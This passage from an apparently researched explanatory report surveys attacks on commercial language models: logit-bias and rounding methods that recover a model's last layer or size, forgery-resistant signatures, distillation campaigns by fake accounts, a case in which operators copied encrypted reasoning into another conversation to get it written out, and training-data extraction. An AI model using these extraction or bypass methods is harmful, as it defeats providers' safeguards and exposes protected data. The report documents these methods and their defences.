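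Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 sets of probabilities from GPT-3.5 Turbo for under $1,000 and found that the singular values dropped somewhere between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty data can only make the dimension look larger. About 500 corrupted outputs would account for the difference. Most known transformers with that dimension have around 7 billion parameters, so they thought GPT-3.5 Turbo probably used about 7 billion parameters for each token. OpenAI has not published a figure to check this against.

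The last layer is a small part of a large model, about 0.4% of the parameters in the LLaMA example. The attack can't continue into the layer before it, because the argument about mixtures fails when there is a nonlinear step between the two layers. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning the last layer, and training a model on the target's answers is a cheaper way to get a useful copy. The hidden dimension is more informative, since it usually rises with the total number of parameters, which companies prefer to keep secret.

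### How OpenAI and Google responded

According to the team's blog post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), they thought of the method in 2020 but saw no use for it until October 2023, when they realised it would work on commercial APIs. They warned the affected companies that December. Google changed its API after the usual 90-day disclosure period, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combined logit bias with logprobs. Anthropic needed no fix because it had never offered logit bias.

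The restriction made the attack more expensive but did not prevent it. Finlayson and colleagues estimated that attacking a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost about $16,000 without logprobs, compared with about $500 with them. They also pointed out that someone has to pay this only once per model. An attacker who knows which mixtures are possible can measure d logits for a new prompt and calculate the rest, so a single published result would make later queries cheaper for everyone.

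Removing logit bias altogether would have stopped every method known at the time, but customers would have lost a useful control. Carlini and colleagues suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would still let customers block words but not encourage them. A cap on the number of biased queries per prompt would also work, unless attackers spread their queries over several accounts. To prevent that, the company would have to pool all its customers' queries, at some risk to their privacy. Adding enough noise to the logits would also stop the attack but, as usual, would make them less useful to honest customers.

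A company could also change the model. The attack depends on the last layer being narrower than the vocabulary, so an extra layer wider than the vocabulary would defeat it. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, that layer would need more than 10 billion weights. It would take fewer resources to mislead the attacker by adding false dimensions filled with random noise too weak to affect the answers. The researchers used this method to make GPT-2 Small look 1,024 dimensions wide.

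Finlayson and colleagues thought that companies should not fix the weakness. A customer who can measure a model's hidden dimension can notice when the company quietly replaces the model with a smaller one. They thought this benefit outweighed the harm, since a competitor gains little from knowing the hidden dimension.

### Estimating size from one logprob and a clock

*Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 2026 most providers no longer offered logit bias and returned at most one logprob per generated token. Its attack, NightVision, works within those limits. It needs only the logprob of each generated token and the time the reply takes.

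Without logit bias, an attacker can't request the logprob of a particular token and gets it only when the model samples that token. Ellis and colleagues used prompts that spread the model's next-token probabilities widely across its vocabulary, and sampled each prompt up to a million times. They kept the tokens that appeared under nearly all the prompts, which gave them a complete table of logprobs for a limited set of tokens, and counted the table's dimensions much as in the 2024 attack. The attack needs so many samples because the set must contain more than d tokens.

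To estimate the number of layers, they sent long inputs and asked for very short replies, so that most of the delay came from reading the input. For a model with L layers and an input of n tokens, this time is roughly

T = β · L · n² · d + α

The attacker finds the constants α and β by timing open models of known size, and can then solve for L. The number of parameters follows from the width and depth. With the paper's default proportions, based on Meta's Llama 3 8B, and a vocabulary of V tokens, it is roughly

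P = 2 · V · d + 13 · L · d²

For Llama 3 8B itself, with V = 128,256, d = 4,096 and L = 32, the formula gives 8.0 billion.

The team tested NightVision on 32 open models with up to 30 billion parameters, hosted on the team's own machines. Its estimates of the hidden dimension were off by 23% on average. Four were exactly right and twelve were within 10%. For models with at least 3 billion parameters, its estimates of the number of layers and the parameter count were off by about 53% on average when the attacker already knew the hidden dimension. When the attack used its own estimate of the hidden dimension, the average error in the parameter count was about 65%. Timing also depends on the model's design. It related to depth differently in the Qwen 3.5 family than in the other models, so an attacker who didn't know the family would misjudge the number of layers.

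The main obstacle is cost. Attacking a typical target took around 400 billion tokens, and the attack used 12 to 190 times as many tokens as the 2024 method would have. At OpenAI's price for GPT-6.2 Astra of $8 per million input tokens, 400 billion tokens would cost $3.2 million. The attack also needs at least one logprob per token, and OpenAI's strongest reasoning models no longer return logprobs.

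### Estimating size from what a model knows

A model's text output alone can also reveal something about its size, because the number of facts a model can store depends on its parameter count. Earlier studies estimated that language models can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. Recall of obscure facts is a better measure of size than reasoning ability, since newer small models often reason as well as older large ones. A model can't deduce the year an obscure museum opened, so it has to have stored that fact.

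For *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) wrote 1,400 such questions, ranging from well-known facts to the research fields of little-known computer scientists, and later dropped 89 as ambiguous or wrong. He put them to 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. The share of correct answers rose by about 16 percentage points for each tenfold increase in size. When he left out each model in turn and predicted its size from the others, the median estimate was off by a factor of 1.48. The 90% range extended to a factor of about 3.2 above or below the estimate.

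These size estimates have very wide ranges for closed models. Li put GPT-5.5 at about 4.7 trillion parameters, with a range from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Li had only two sizes of open model above about a trillion parameters to calibrate against, so estimates for the largest models are even less certain.

Refusals are a bigger problem than the width of the bands, because Li counts "I don't know" as a failure to know. Scores rise 16 points with each tenfold increase in size, so a model that knows the answers to 10% of the questions but declines to give them will be estimated at less than a quarter of its real size. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from 1.3 trillion parameters for version 4.6 to 236 billion for version 4.8. He attributes the fall to more frequent refusals and treats such figures as lower limits.

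The size estimates also depend on how answers are scored. An earlier version of the paper subtracted marks for wrong answers. Two outside readers, Sturb and LawrenceC, found that the code did not match the paper's description and that the estimates for the largest models depended heavily on this penalty. Li dropped it in the revision. In his own comparison, changing the penalty can change the estimates for a company's models by a factor of two or three while hardly affecting the fit to the open models. A good fit to open models is therefore weak evidence that a particular estimate for a closed model is right.

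*Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (Nikolić, 2026) instead measured how well models remember famous texts. Almost every developer trains on the Bible, *Hamlet* and *Alice in Wonderland*, and larger models remember them better. Nikolić gave each model fragments of 4 to 24 tokens from 37 such texts and asked for the next word. Four obscure texts served as a baseline for how well a model guesses words it hasn't memorised. With several phrasings of each request, this came to 123,000 prompts per model.

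The method worked well on 19 dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. When Nikolić held out each one in turn, every estimate was within a factor of two of the true size. It worked less well on mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, so he calculated a minimum size for these instead. For the 16 open models he tried, the minimum was between 11% and 86% of the true size. Closed models may have either design, so Nikolić gave only minimum sizes for them, such as 433 billion parameters for Claude Opus 4.6 and 111 billion for GPT-4.1. Li's estimate of 2.2 trillion for GPT-4.1 is compatible with Nikolić's minimum, but a minimum that low rules out little.

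Different methods give very different sizes for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Finlayson and colleagues guessed that it used around 7 billion parameters per token. Nikolić put the total at 9 billion or more. Li reports that the model answered 62.2% of his questions correctly, which corresponds to roughly 250 billion parameters on his scale. A mixture-of-experts design might explain much of the gap, since Li's scale reflects all the parameters and Finlayson's guess covers only the active ones. OpenAI may also have changed the model between the studies, and outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

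Nikolić's method also requires models that can answer without reasoning first, because hidden reasoning could improve the guesses. This rules out GPT-6 Astra, among others. Li's questions work with reasoning on or off, but in his tests turning it on changed scores by −11 to +17 points, enough to change an estimate severalfold.

### What rounding reveals

The 2024 attack could recover only the differences between logits, because the softmax cancels any constant added to all of them. In exact arithmetic, no logit bias would reveal that constant. *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* (Chen and Gong, 2026) showed in October that rounding in floating-point arithmetic reveals it.

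Computers commonly store such numbers in 32 bits, which leaves small gaps between the values they can represent. The gaps double at every power of two. For example, neighbouring values are about 0.0000019 apart just below 32 and about 0.0000038 apart just above it.

Suppose two tokens have logits of 30 and 28. Logits of 29.875 and 27.875 would give the same probabilities, but an attacker who sees only the output token can use rounding to tell the two cases apart. The attacker adds 2 to the first token's logit and 4.0000014 to the second's, so that in exact arithmetic the second token always wins by 0.0000014. In the first case, the totals are 32 and 32.0000014. The computer rounds the second total down to 32, creating a tie that the first token can win. In the other case, the totals are 31.875 and 31.8750014. The numbers a computer can represent are closer together below 32, so it rounds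 the second total up and the second token wins.

By repeating such comparisons, Chen and Gong could recover the exact logits of two tokens in at most 52 queries, provided they knew roughly the range of the values. In tests on a small open model, Qwen3-0.6B, they searched two ranges fixed in advance and needed about 120 queries on average. They succeeded on all 128 inputs with each of three widely used programs for running language models. Searching 34 ranges on another small model, GPT-Neo, took about 2,400 queries per input. They also recovered the whole last layer of a tiny model, with 512 tokens and 64 hidden dimensions, from chosen tokens alone. An unknown mixing of columns remained, as in the 2024 attack, but they no longer had to leave out the part of W that shifts all the logits together. The recovery took at least 96 inputs and about 14,300 token choices per input, or about 1.4 million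 in total.

The researchers ran all these tests on servers they controlled. On a commercial service, the logits may change slightly between queries, for example when the server processes a different number of requests at once. In one test, changing that number from one to four altered the recovered values for 15 of 16 inputs. The attack also requires logit bias. A company that wants to keep offering logit bias can block the leak by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before adding the bias, which makes the two cases above identical. In Chen and Gong's tests, this removed every difference they could detect without changing which tokens the model chose under random biases.

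### Identifying a model from its outputs

The structure that reveals a model's width can also identify the model, because even models of the same width have different matrices and so allow different mixtures of logits. Finlayson and colleagues showed in 2024 that a single full set of probabilities is enough to tell which of several models produced it, even when those models are versions of one model saved at different points in training. A customer can use this to check whether a provider has changed a model. If the model's answers change but the possible mixtures stay the same, the provider has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only part of the model. If the mixtures change too, the provider has altered the last layer.

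However, this signature is easy to forge. Anyone with d outputs can combine them in new proportions to produce a result that looks as if it came from the same model. *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2025), by the same researchers, uses a second constraint that is much harder to imitate. Carlini and colleagues had described this constraint in an appendix.

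Almost every modern language model rescales its hidden vector to a fixed length just before the last layer. In the toy model with two hidden dimensions, this would put every hidden vector on a circle. The matrix W then stretches the circle into an ellipse that contains all the model's logits. With more dimensions, the circle becomes a sphere and the ellipse becomes an ellipsoid. Someone who knows the ellipse can check an output by reversing the stretching and testing whether the result has the right length.

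The researchers tested this on four open models, first adjusting each model's outputs to fit the possible mixtures of the others, which amounts to forging the older signature. The adjusted outputs were still closest to the true source's ellipse by several orders of magnitude, so the test identified the right model every time.

Mixing old outputs no longer works for a forger, because the average of two outputs lies inside the ellipse, not on it. If the forger knew W exactly, they could correct the length. But they know only W · G, and without G they can't tell the ellipse's shape. They have to work it out from about d(d + 3)/2 outputs, which is five for the toy model and about 8.4 million for a model 4,096 wide.

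At OpenAI's prices in September 2025, collecting the outputs would have cost about $1,000 for babbage-002 and $150,000 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. For a model 8,192 wide at GPT-4 Turbo's prices, it would have cost over $16 million. The forger would then have to fit the ellipse, which takes 64 times longer each time the model's width doubles, because the time grows with the sixth power of the width. Finlayson and colleagues fitted the ellipse of a model 64 wide. Extrapolating from tests on small ellipses, they estimated that fitting one for a typical 70-billion-parameter model would take thousands of years on 64 processors.

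An October 2025 paper proposed using the ellipse as a secret key. A company would give it to a trusted third party, who could then settle disputes over whether the company's model had produced a harmful answer. However, nobody has proved that a forger must fit the whole ellipse, and even the known method is far easier than breaking a modern cipher. A forger could also save genuine outputs and splice them into a conversation that never took place. The check also needs logprobs, which OpenAI was the only major commercial provider to supply at the time, and only for a handful of models.

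## Training a rival model on another model's answers

An attacker can recover at most the last layer of a commercial language model's weights. A rival that wants a working product can instead train its own model on the commercial model's answers. AI companies call this distillation and routinely use it to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American models without permission, often through false accounts.

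### Probabilities and text

Distillation originally had a narrower meaning. In 2015 Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean described how to train one model, the student, to match the whole probability distribution of another, the teacher. In the earlier example, a model continued "She drank a cup of" with "tea", "coffee" or "soup". Suppose that model is the teacher and a student starts with probabilities of 0.40, 0.40 and 0.20. Training moves each of the student's logits in proportion to the gap between the two models:

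| Token | Teacher | Student | Push from the full distribution | Push from the word "tea" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tea | 0.665 | 0.40 | +0.265 | +0.60 |
| coffee | 0.245 | 0.40 | −0.155 | −0.40 |
| soup | 0.090 | 0.20 | −0.110 | −0.20 |

The last column shows the result of training the student only on the teacher's text. Training treats "tea" as the only right answer, so it lowers the probability of "coffee" much too far. If the teacher continued the same sentence many times, "coffee" would appear in about a quarter of the replies and the errors would average out, but a training set rarely repeats a sentence that often.

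Nathan Lambert, who has helped build the open Olmo language models, points out in *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, an essay in his newsletter Interconnects, that APIs don't expose the information the original distillation method needs. Even the logit-bias attack of 2024, at about 25,000 queries for each position in the text, would have needed 12.5 million queries for a 500-token answer. A rival that trains on the text alone gets all 500 tokens with one query, and can use them even if its own model splits words differently. Lambert therefore thinks "synthetic data" describes today's practice better than "distillation". Neither form of training recovers the teacher's weights, unlike the equation solving that copied Amazon's classifiers.

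### Why reasoning is worth more than answers

A student model learns little from a final answer alone. If the answer to a maths problem is 42, training corrects the student only at "42", and the student may learn to guess instead of calculate. If the teacher model also writes out 800 tokens of working, training corrects the student at every token, and the student learns to produce the intermediate results. It can then work through new problems the same way, and each step is easier to predict from the previous one than the answer is from the question.

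According to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, Anthropic trained student models on the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 and tested them on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. A student trained on the full reasoning scored 80.4%, compared with 71.8% for one trained on summaries of it. The full reasoning clearly helps, but a rival who gets only summaries still ends up with a capable model. The experiment gives no figure for training on final answers alone.

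Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that data from a teacher model would be very hard to train on without the teacher's reasoning. He also thinks copied reasoning explains why some Chinese models call themselves Claude, since they learn to predict the teacher's text, including the parts that mention the teacher's name.

Companies have responded by hiding their models' reasoning. Google at first showed customers Gemini's reasoning but quickly withdrew it, and Lambert thinks this was probably for fear of distillation. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in early 2025, OpenAI accused it of tricking OpenAI's API into revealing reasoning hidden from customers.

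### Copies of translators and of ChatGPT

Eric Wallace, Mitchell Stern and Dawn Song showed in *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) that a commercial translation service could be copied using only the text it returned. They sent sentences to the services of Google, Bing and Systran and trained their own models on the translations. They tested English to German and a harder pair, Nepali to English, for which much less training text exists. The copies came within 0.6 points of the originals on BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with human translations. They estimated that the English-to-German data could cost as little as $10.

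The researchers then used the copies to find mistakes in the commercial services. Because they had the copies' weights, they could calculate which small change to a sentence would disrupt its translation most. Many of the resulting errors also appeared in the commercial services, just as adversarial images often carry over from one classifier to another. Google translated "100°F" correctly in a cry for help, but when the researchers changed it to "102°F", the German version gave the temperature as 22°C instead of about 39°C. Other inputs made the services leave out part of a sentence or produce vulgar text.

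Wallace, Stern and Song also tested a defence in which the service replaces some translations with others of similar meaning that would mislead a model trained on them. This hurt the copies more than the original, but it made the original slower and somewhat less accurate.

The team's queries covered the translator's one job well, but a general chatbot is much harder to cover. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Arnav Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output. On standard tests of knowledge and skill, the copies barely improved on the models they started from, except on tasks that the copied data covered well. Crowd workers still rated about 70% of the copies' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's, because the copies had learned its confident, well-organised style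 and the raters had not noticed the factual errors.

In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues concluded that broad imitation would require either an impractical amount of data or a much stronger starting model. By 2026, the companies accused of distillation had strong models of their own, and at least two had apparently collected data on a scale that Gudibande's team had considered impractical.

### Anthropic's accusations

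Anthropic made its first detailed accusations on 23 February 2026 in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It counted more than 16 million exchanges with Claude from about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributed them to three companies:

| Company | Exchanges | Main targets |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, politically safe replies |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis, operating a computer, vision |
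| MiniMax | over 13 million | Coding over many steps, tool use |

DeepSeek is the best known of the three, but it accounted for less than 1% of the exchanges. It asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which produces training data even when the real reasoning is hidden. It also had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria and draft replies about dissidents and party leaders that would pass Chinese censorship.

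Anthropic attributed the campaigns to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax based on IP addresses, request metadata, and what other companies had observed. It traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Anthropic described this evidence but didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't verify who was behind the accounts.

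The figures then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese laboratories and attributing 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation that sought the reasoning of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 (ClawBeat, 2026, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*, summarizing an article in The Hacker News). Of the seven, ClawBeat names Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and Xiaomi.

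Some laboratories used real users' questions instead of inventing their own. They sent Claude their own models' conversations with users, passed customers' requests to Claude without telling the customers, or bought transcripts of other people's Claude sessions from resellers. These questions are valuable because they show what customers want a model to do. Lambert notes that good prompts are now often harder to obtain than good answers.

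Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Only one of its cases, a distillation campaign, involved Anthropic's strongest model families, Fable and Mythos.

### The agencies' advisory and its dates

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI published a cybersecurity advisory on distillation by Chinese AI companies. The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They called distillation the core of these companies' strategy.

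The dates in the section on DeepSeek do not fit together. The agencies write that DeepSeek drew on twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models came out later, including these six:

| Listed model | Public release |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 | February 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 |
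| Grok 4 | July 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 |

The other two are previews of Gemini 2.5 from the spring of 2025. DeepSeek could not have used any of these eight models for the original V3 or R1, and the last three in the table came out after the period the agencies give. The agencies may have meant later versions of V3 and R1, both of which DeepSeek updated during 2025, and may have given the wrong end date.

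That explanation does not fix the problem with the agencies' point about cost. They call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the value of the distilled data. But the figure is for the original V3, and of the twelve models, only GPT-4, GPT-4o and possibly the one listed as "GPT-4 Mini" were available when DeepSeek trained it. DeepSeek may well have copied from those, but the list of newer models is not evidence that it did.

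The section on Moonshot has a similar problem. The agencies include GPT-oss-20b among the models that Moonshot distilled, but OpenAI published that model's weights for anyone to download and use. They also write that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, an accusation White House officials had made in July. Shen (2026) reported in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, which would have left Moonshot two weeks to train a new frontier model. Developers usually add copied answers late in training, so the dates do not rule out a small contribution. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3, though its answers could help a later model.

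### OpenAI's encrypted reasoning

OpenAI published its own case on 30 September. Its API gives customers' programs an encrypted copy of the model's hidden reasoning, which customers can't read but their programs can send back later so that the model can continue where it left off. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the operators copied encrypted reasoning from one conversation into another and got the model to write it out in plain text. They didn't have to break the encryption, because the model could already read the contents.

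OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July. On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each, so a limit on queries per account would not have caught them. The number of suspicious users had reached 15,000 by 28 July, when OpenAI stopped the campaign. It banned the accounts, tightened sign-up and fixed the bug. Outside researchers reported a similar weakness to OpenAI in August, and OpenAI warned that other companies' models had it too.

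OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but was unsure whether all the activity was connected. Johnson notes that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for the attribution and told him it was withholding further details for security reasons.

### The replies

China's foreign ministry rejected the advisory the day after it appeared. Its spokesperson, Mao Ning, urged the US to stop making "unfounded accusations or smears" and credited China's progress to its own technological strength, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately answer the reporter's questions. After the June accusation against Alibaba, Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, told the state-run Global Times that Anthropic was trying to "kick away the ladder"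 (Chen and Zhang, *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, 2026). Tian also said that the whole industry uses distillation.

Neither reply addresses Anthropic's account records. The researchers Shen quotes objected more specifically to the July claims about Kimi K3. They said that the officials had not justified the claims, and that copying an AI model's output is not theft of intellectual property because the output is not under copyright. The second objection may be right in law, but it does not settle whether the companies broke a contract or opened accounts under false names.

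### What copied answers can achieve

A separate dispute is about how much the copying helped. Using Anthropic's February counts for Moonshot and MiniMax, and assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated that they had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens. That is at least a thousand times as much as Gudibande and colleagues used in 2023. Lambert's own team fine-tuned Olmo 3 on only about 20 billion tokens of worked examples. He therefore thinks the two companies could have improved their models meaningfully, but that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were little more than an experiment.

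At GPT-6.2 Astra's price of $40 per million output tokens, Lambert's range would cost $6 million to $16 million. The agencies report that the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them between developers, so the companies may have paid much less.

Lambert doubts that even this much data was decisive, because it helps at the fine-tuning stage. A developer first trains a model on a vast amount of general text, then fine-tunes it on worked examples, which can come from another company's model. In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts each problem many times, a checker scores the attempts, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The model has to produce these attempts itself, because Claude's solution to a problem doesn't show where the model being trained tends to go wrong, and that model might never write anything like it. The developer must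 therefore generate the attempts on its own chips, which takes up most of the computing in reinforcement learning.

Beren, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, makes the same argument and adds a precedent. DeepSeek trained one early version of R1 by reinforcement learning alone, without worked examples. This was less efficient and the model behaved a little oddly, but it learned to reason. Beren concludes that copied reasoning saves time and money but is not essential. Chinese companies could also pay their own experts to write out solutions, as American companies already do.

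Claude can still be used in reinforcement learning to grade the student model's attempts, and Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used it this way. Lambert's point about the source of the attempts does not apply here, because the student produces them itself. He has other doubts about this use, writing that the February campaign was tiny by the standards of reinforcement learning, that AI graders are unreliable, and that nobody could afford to run a model as expensive as Fable on every attempt.

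The best choice of teacher model is less obvious than the accusations imply. Teams that publish their training recipes have struggled to benefit from the strongest available models, and a smaller model is often the best teacher. Lambert thinks distillation matters less than it used to, because reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance.

In *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models*, Wildeford thinks that the effect will grow because AI systems increasingly help with AI research, so a company that copies a good model today is also better placed to develop the next one. Kevin Xu of Interconnected Capital, cited in Lambert's *The distillation panic*, concludes nearly the opposite: companies that rely on copying may never learn the techniques they would need to take the lead. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, went further than Xu, and too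 far, when he said that companies that distil American models can never get ahead of them. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was for a time better than the larger Claude Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to distillation from Opus.

A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the copied data, but none of the accusers has published such a test for a Chinese model. The agencies infer from the size and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy. Size and sophistication show how much the companies wanted the data, but the benefit could still have been small. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures do not quantify distillation's role in China's AI sector. The evidence best supports Lambert's middle position that the data was probably useful, especially in areas where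 a company was just starting, but that a company also needed a strong model and a great deal of its own computing to benefit.

### Are false accounts public access?

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad. The laboratories therefore bought access from resellers, which ran large networks of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic found that the operators of one network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' queries with those of unrelated customers.

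These companies had to lie to get access at this scale, but the technique requires only public access. The average account in the February campaigns sent about 700 queries, and an American start-up could easily send that many under its own name.

Honest customers can also break the rules, because the large AI companies' terms of service generally forbid using answers to build a competing model. Lambert writes that the companies have hardly ever enforced this. Elon Musk answered "Partly" when asked in court whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's technology. Lambert wants to reserve words like "abuse" and "jailbreaking" for tricks that extract what a developer meant to hide, so that ordinary training on another model's answers doesn't come to be seen as criminal. OpenAI's July case would count as abuse by his definition, even though the operators used only the normal interface.

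Some of the conduct in the September accusations goes beyond public access. According to ClawBeat, the laboratories used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained API keys. A company that buys transcripts of other people's sessions is closer to an eavesdropper, since it sends no queries itself.

### Anthropic's 90 to 99 percent

In February, Anthropic's defences were mainly software that looked for suspicious patterns, stricter checks on new accounts and sharing information with other companies. On 12 October, it announced in *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* that newer methods had cut the data distillers harvested by around 90 to 99 percent. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the more precise claim that distillers were extracting 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens than before.

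Anthropic measured this from its own traffic and described the evidence as early. It can count only the extraction it detects. If some distillers switched to a method it could not yet detect, they would disappear from the count, and that would look like success.

许 describes three layers of defence. The first restricts access to Claude's reasoning. On Claude Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, API accounts created after 31 August can no longer edit the conversation history that Claude sees, which distillers had done to make repeated attempts to extract the reasoning. Older Claude models can't read newer ones' reasoning, and with Claude Sonnet 5.5 only the organisation that made a request can use the reasoning it produced. The second layer is a two-stage classifier that blocks attempts to make Claude repeat its reasoning, including in translation. The third discourages repeated attempts by lowering usage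 limits for accounts that keep trying and, since 24 September, charging for blocked requests. Anthropic has also banned tens of thousands of accounts, some within two hours of their first attempt.

Defenses against distillation also burden honest customers. Some developers have had to rewrite software that edited the conversation record. Anthropic puts the classifier's false-alarm rate below 0.1%, but if that applies to each request, a business that sends a million requests could have up to 1,000 wrongly blocked and would pay for them. Anthropic acknowledged that it lost meaningful revenue by turning away distillers whose traffic ran to trillions of tokens, and it concedes that companies have a financial reason not to act against paying distillers.

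Most of these measures protect only the reasoning. Distillers can still collect final answers, finished code and grades, and in Anthropic's experiment a student model that learned from summarised reasoning scored 71.8%. The ban on editing the conversation does not cover older accounts, and nothing can take back data that distillers already have. Distillers can also switch to another company's model. Anthropic warns of this and urges other developers to adopt similar defences.

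The US agencies also recommend that AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers, to make the data less useful. This resembles the defence that Wallace, Stern and Song tried on machine translators in 2020, and it has a similar drawback. An honest customer whom the company wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing it, whereas a blocked customer would at least know something was wrong and could complain.

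Lambert thinks that companies can hardly stop distillation altogether while they sell access to their best models through an API, and that limits on chip sales would do more to slow Chinese developers. Anthropic wants both chip limits and action against distillation. It argues that distillation weakens existing chip controls by giving Chinese companies another way to get the same capabilities, and that copied models are unlikely to keep the originals' safeguards against misuse.

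### What the lag of open models can show

Several of the accused companies publish their models' weights, so the gap between open and closed models might seem to measure how much they gain from copying. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on public sale. In October, the research group Epoch AI had estimated the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

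These figures show roughly how long a closed model's public lead lasts. Copying would shorten the gap, but so would good research in China, and benchmark scores can't separate the two effects. Lambert also believes Chinese laboratories approach benchmarks in a way that makes their models look somewhat closer to the frontier than they are. The American companies have stronger models they have not released, so the gap to the best existing model is probably longer than three months.

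The December figure is also not a test of Anthropic's new defences. Moonshot released K3.1 Pro on 23 October, eleven days after Anthropic announced them, and must have collected most of its training data before the announcement. Models that Chinese companies begin training in 2027 will be more informative. If those models fall further behind, possible explanations will include better defences and faster progress inside the American companies.

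## Training text and pictures recovered from generative models

Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word. An attacker who can provoke this gets text that other people wrote, such as contact details, source code or most of a novel. Image generators can also reproduce training photographs.

### Extractable memorization

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, define a passage x from the training data as extractably memorized if someone without access to that data can write a prompt p for which

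Gen(p) = x

where Gen is the model's procedure for generating text. A related term, discoverable memorization, covers passages that the model completes when a tester gives it their true opening words. Developers can run that test on their own data, but outsiders usually can't.

Model output counts as recovered training text only if the match is long enough to rule out coincidence. Nasr and colleagues compared the largest public training sets with news articles written after the sets were compiled and found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations. They therefore counted only exact matches of at least 50 tokens, or about 38 words.

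The study also measured how much memorized text an outsider's attack misses. It tested about 16,600 passages on GPT-Neo 6B, an open model with public training data. In the developer's test, which gives the model the true opening of each passage, the model completed 5,010 of them. An attack that used no training data recovered 1,799 of these, or 36%, plus 618 that the developer's test had missed.

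### Why models memorize

During training, a language model learns to give a high probability to each next token of its training text. It can predict most text fairly well from general patterns, but these don't help with a random string. A hexadecimal digit has 16 possible values, so a model that knows only that a string is 32 random hexadecimal digits gives the right string a probability of 1 in 16^32, or about 1 in 3 × 10^38. It can do better only by storing the string, so each time the string appears in training, the weights move towards storing it.

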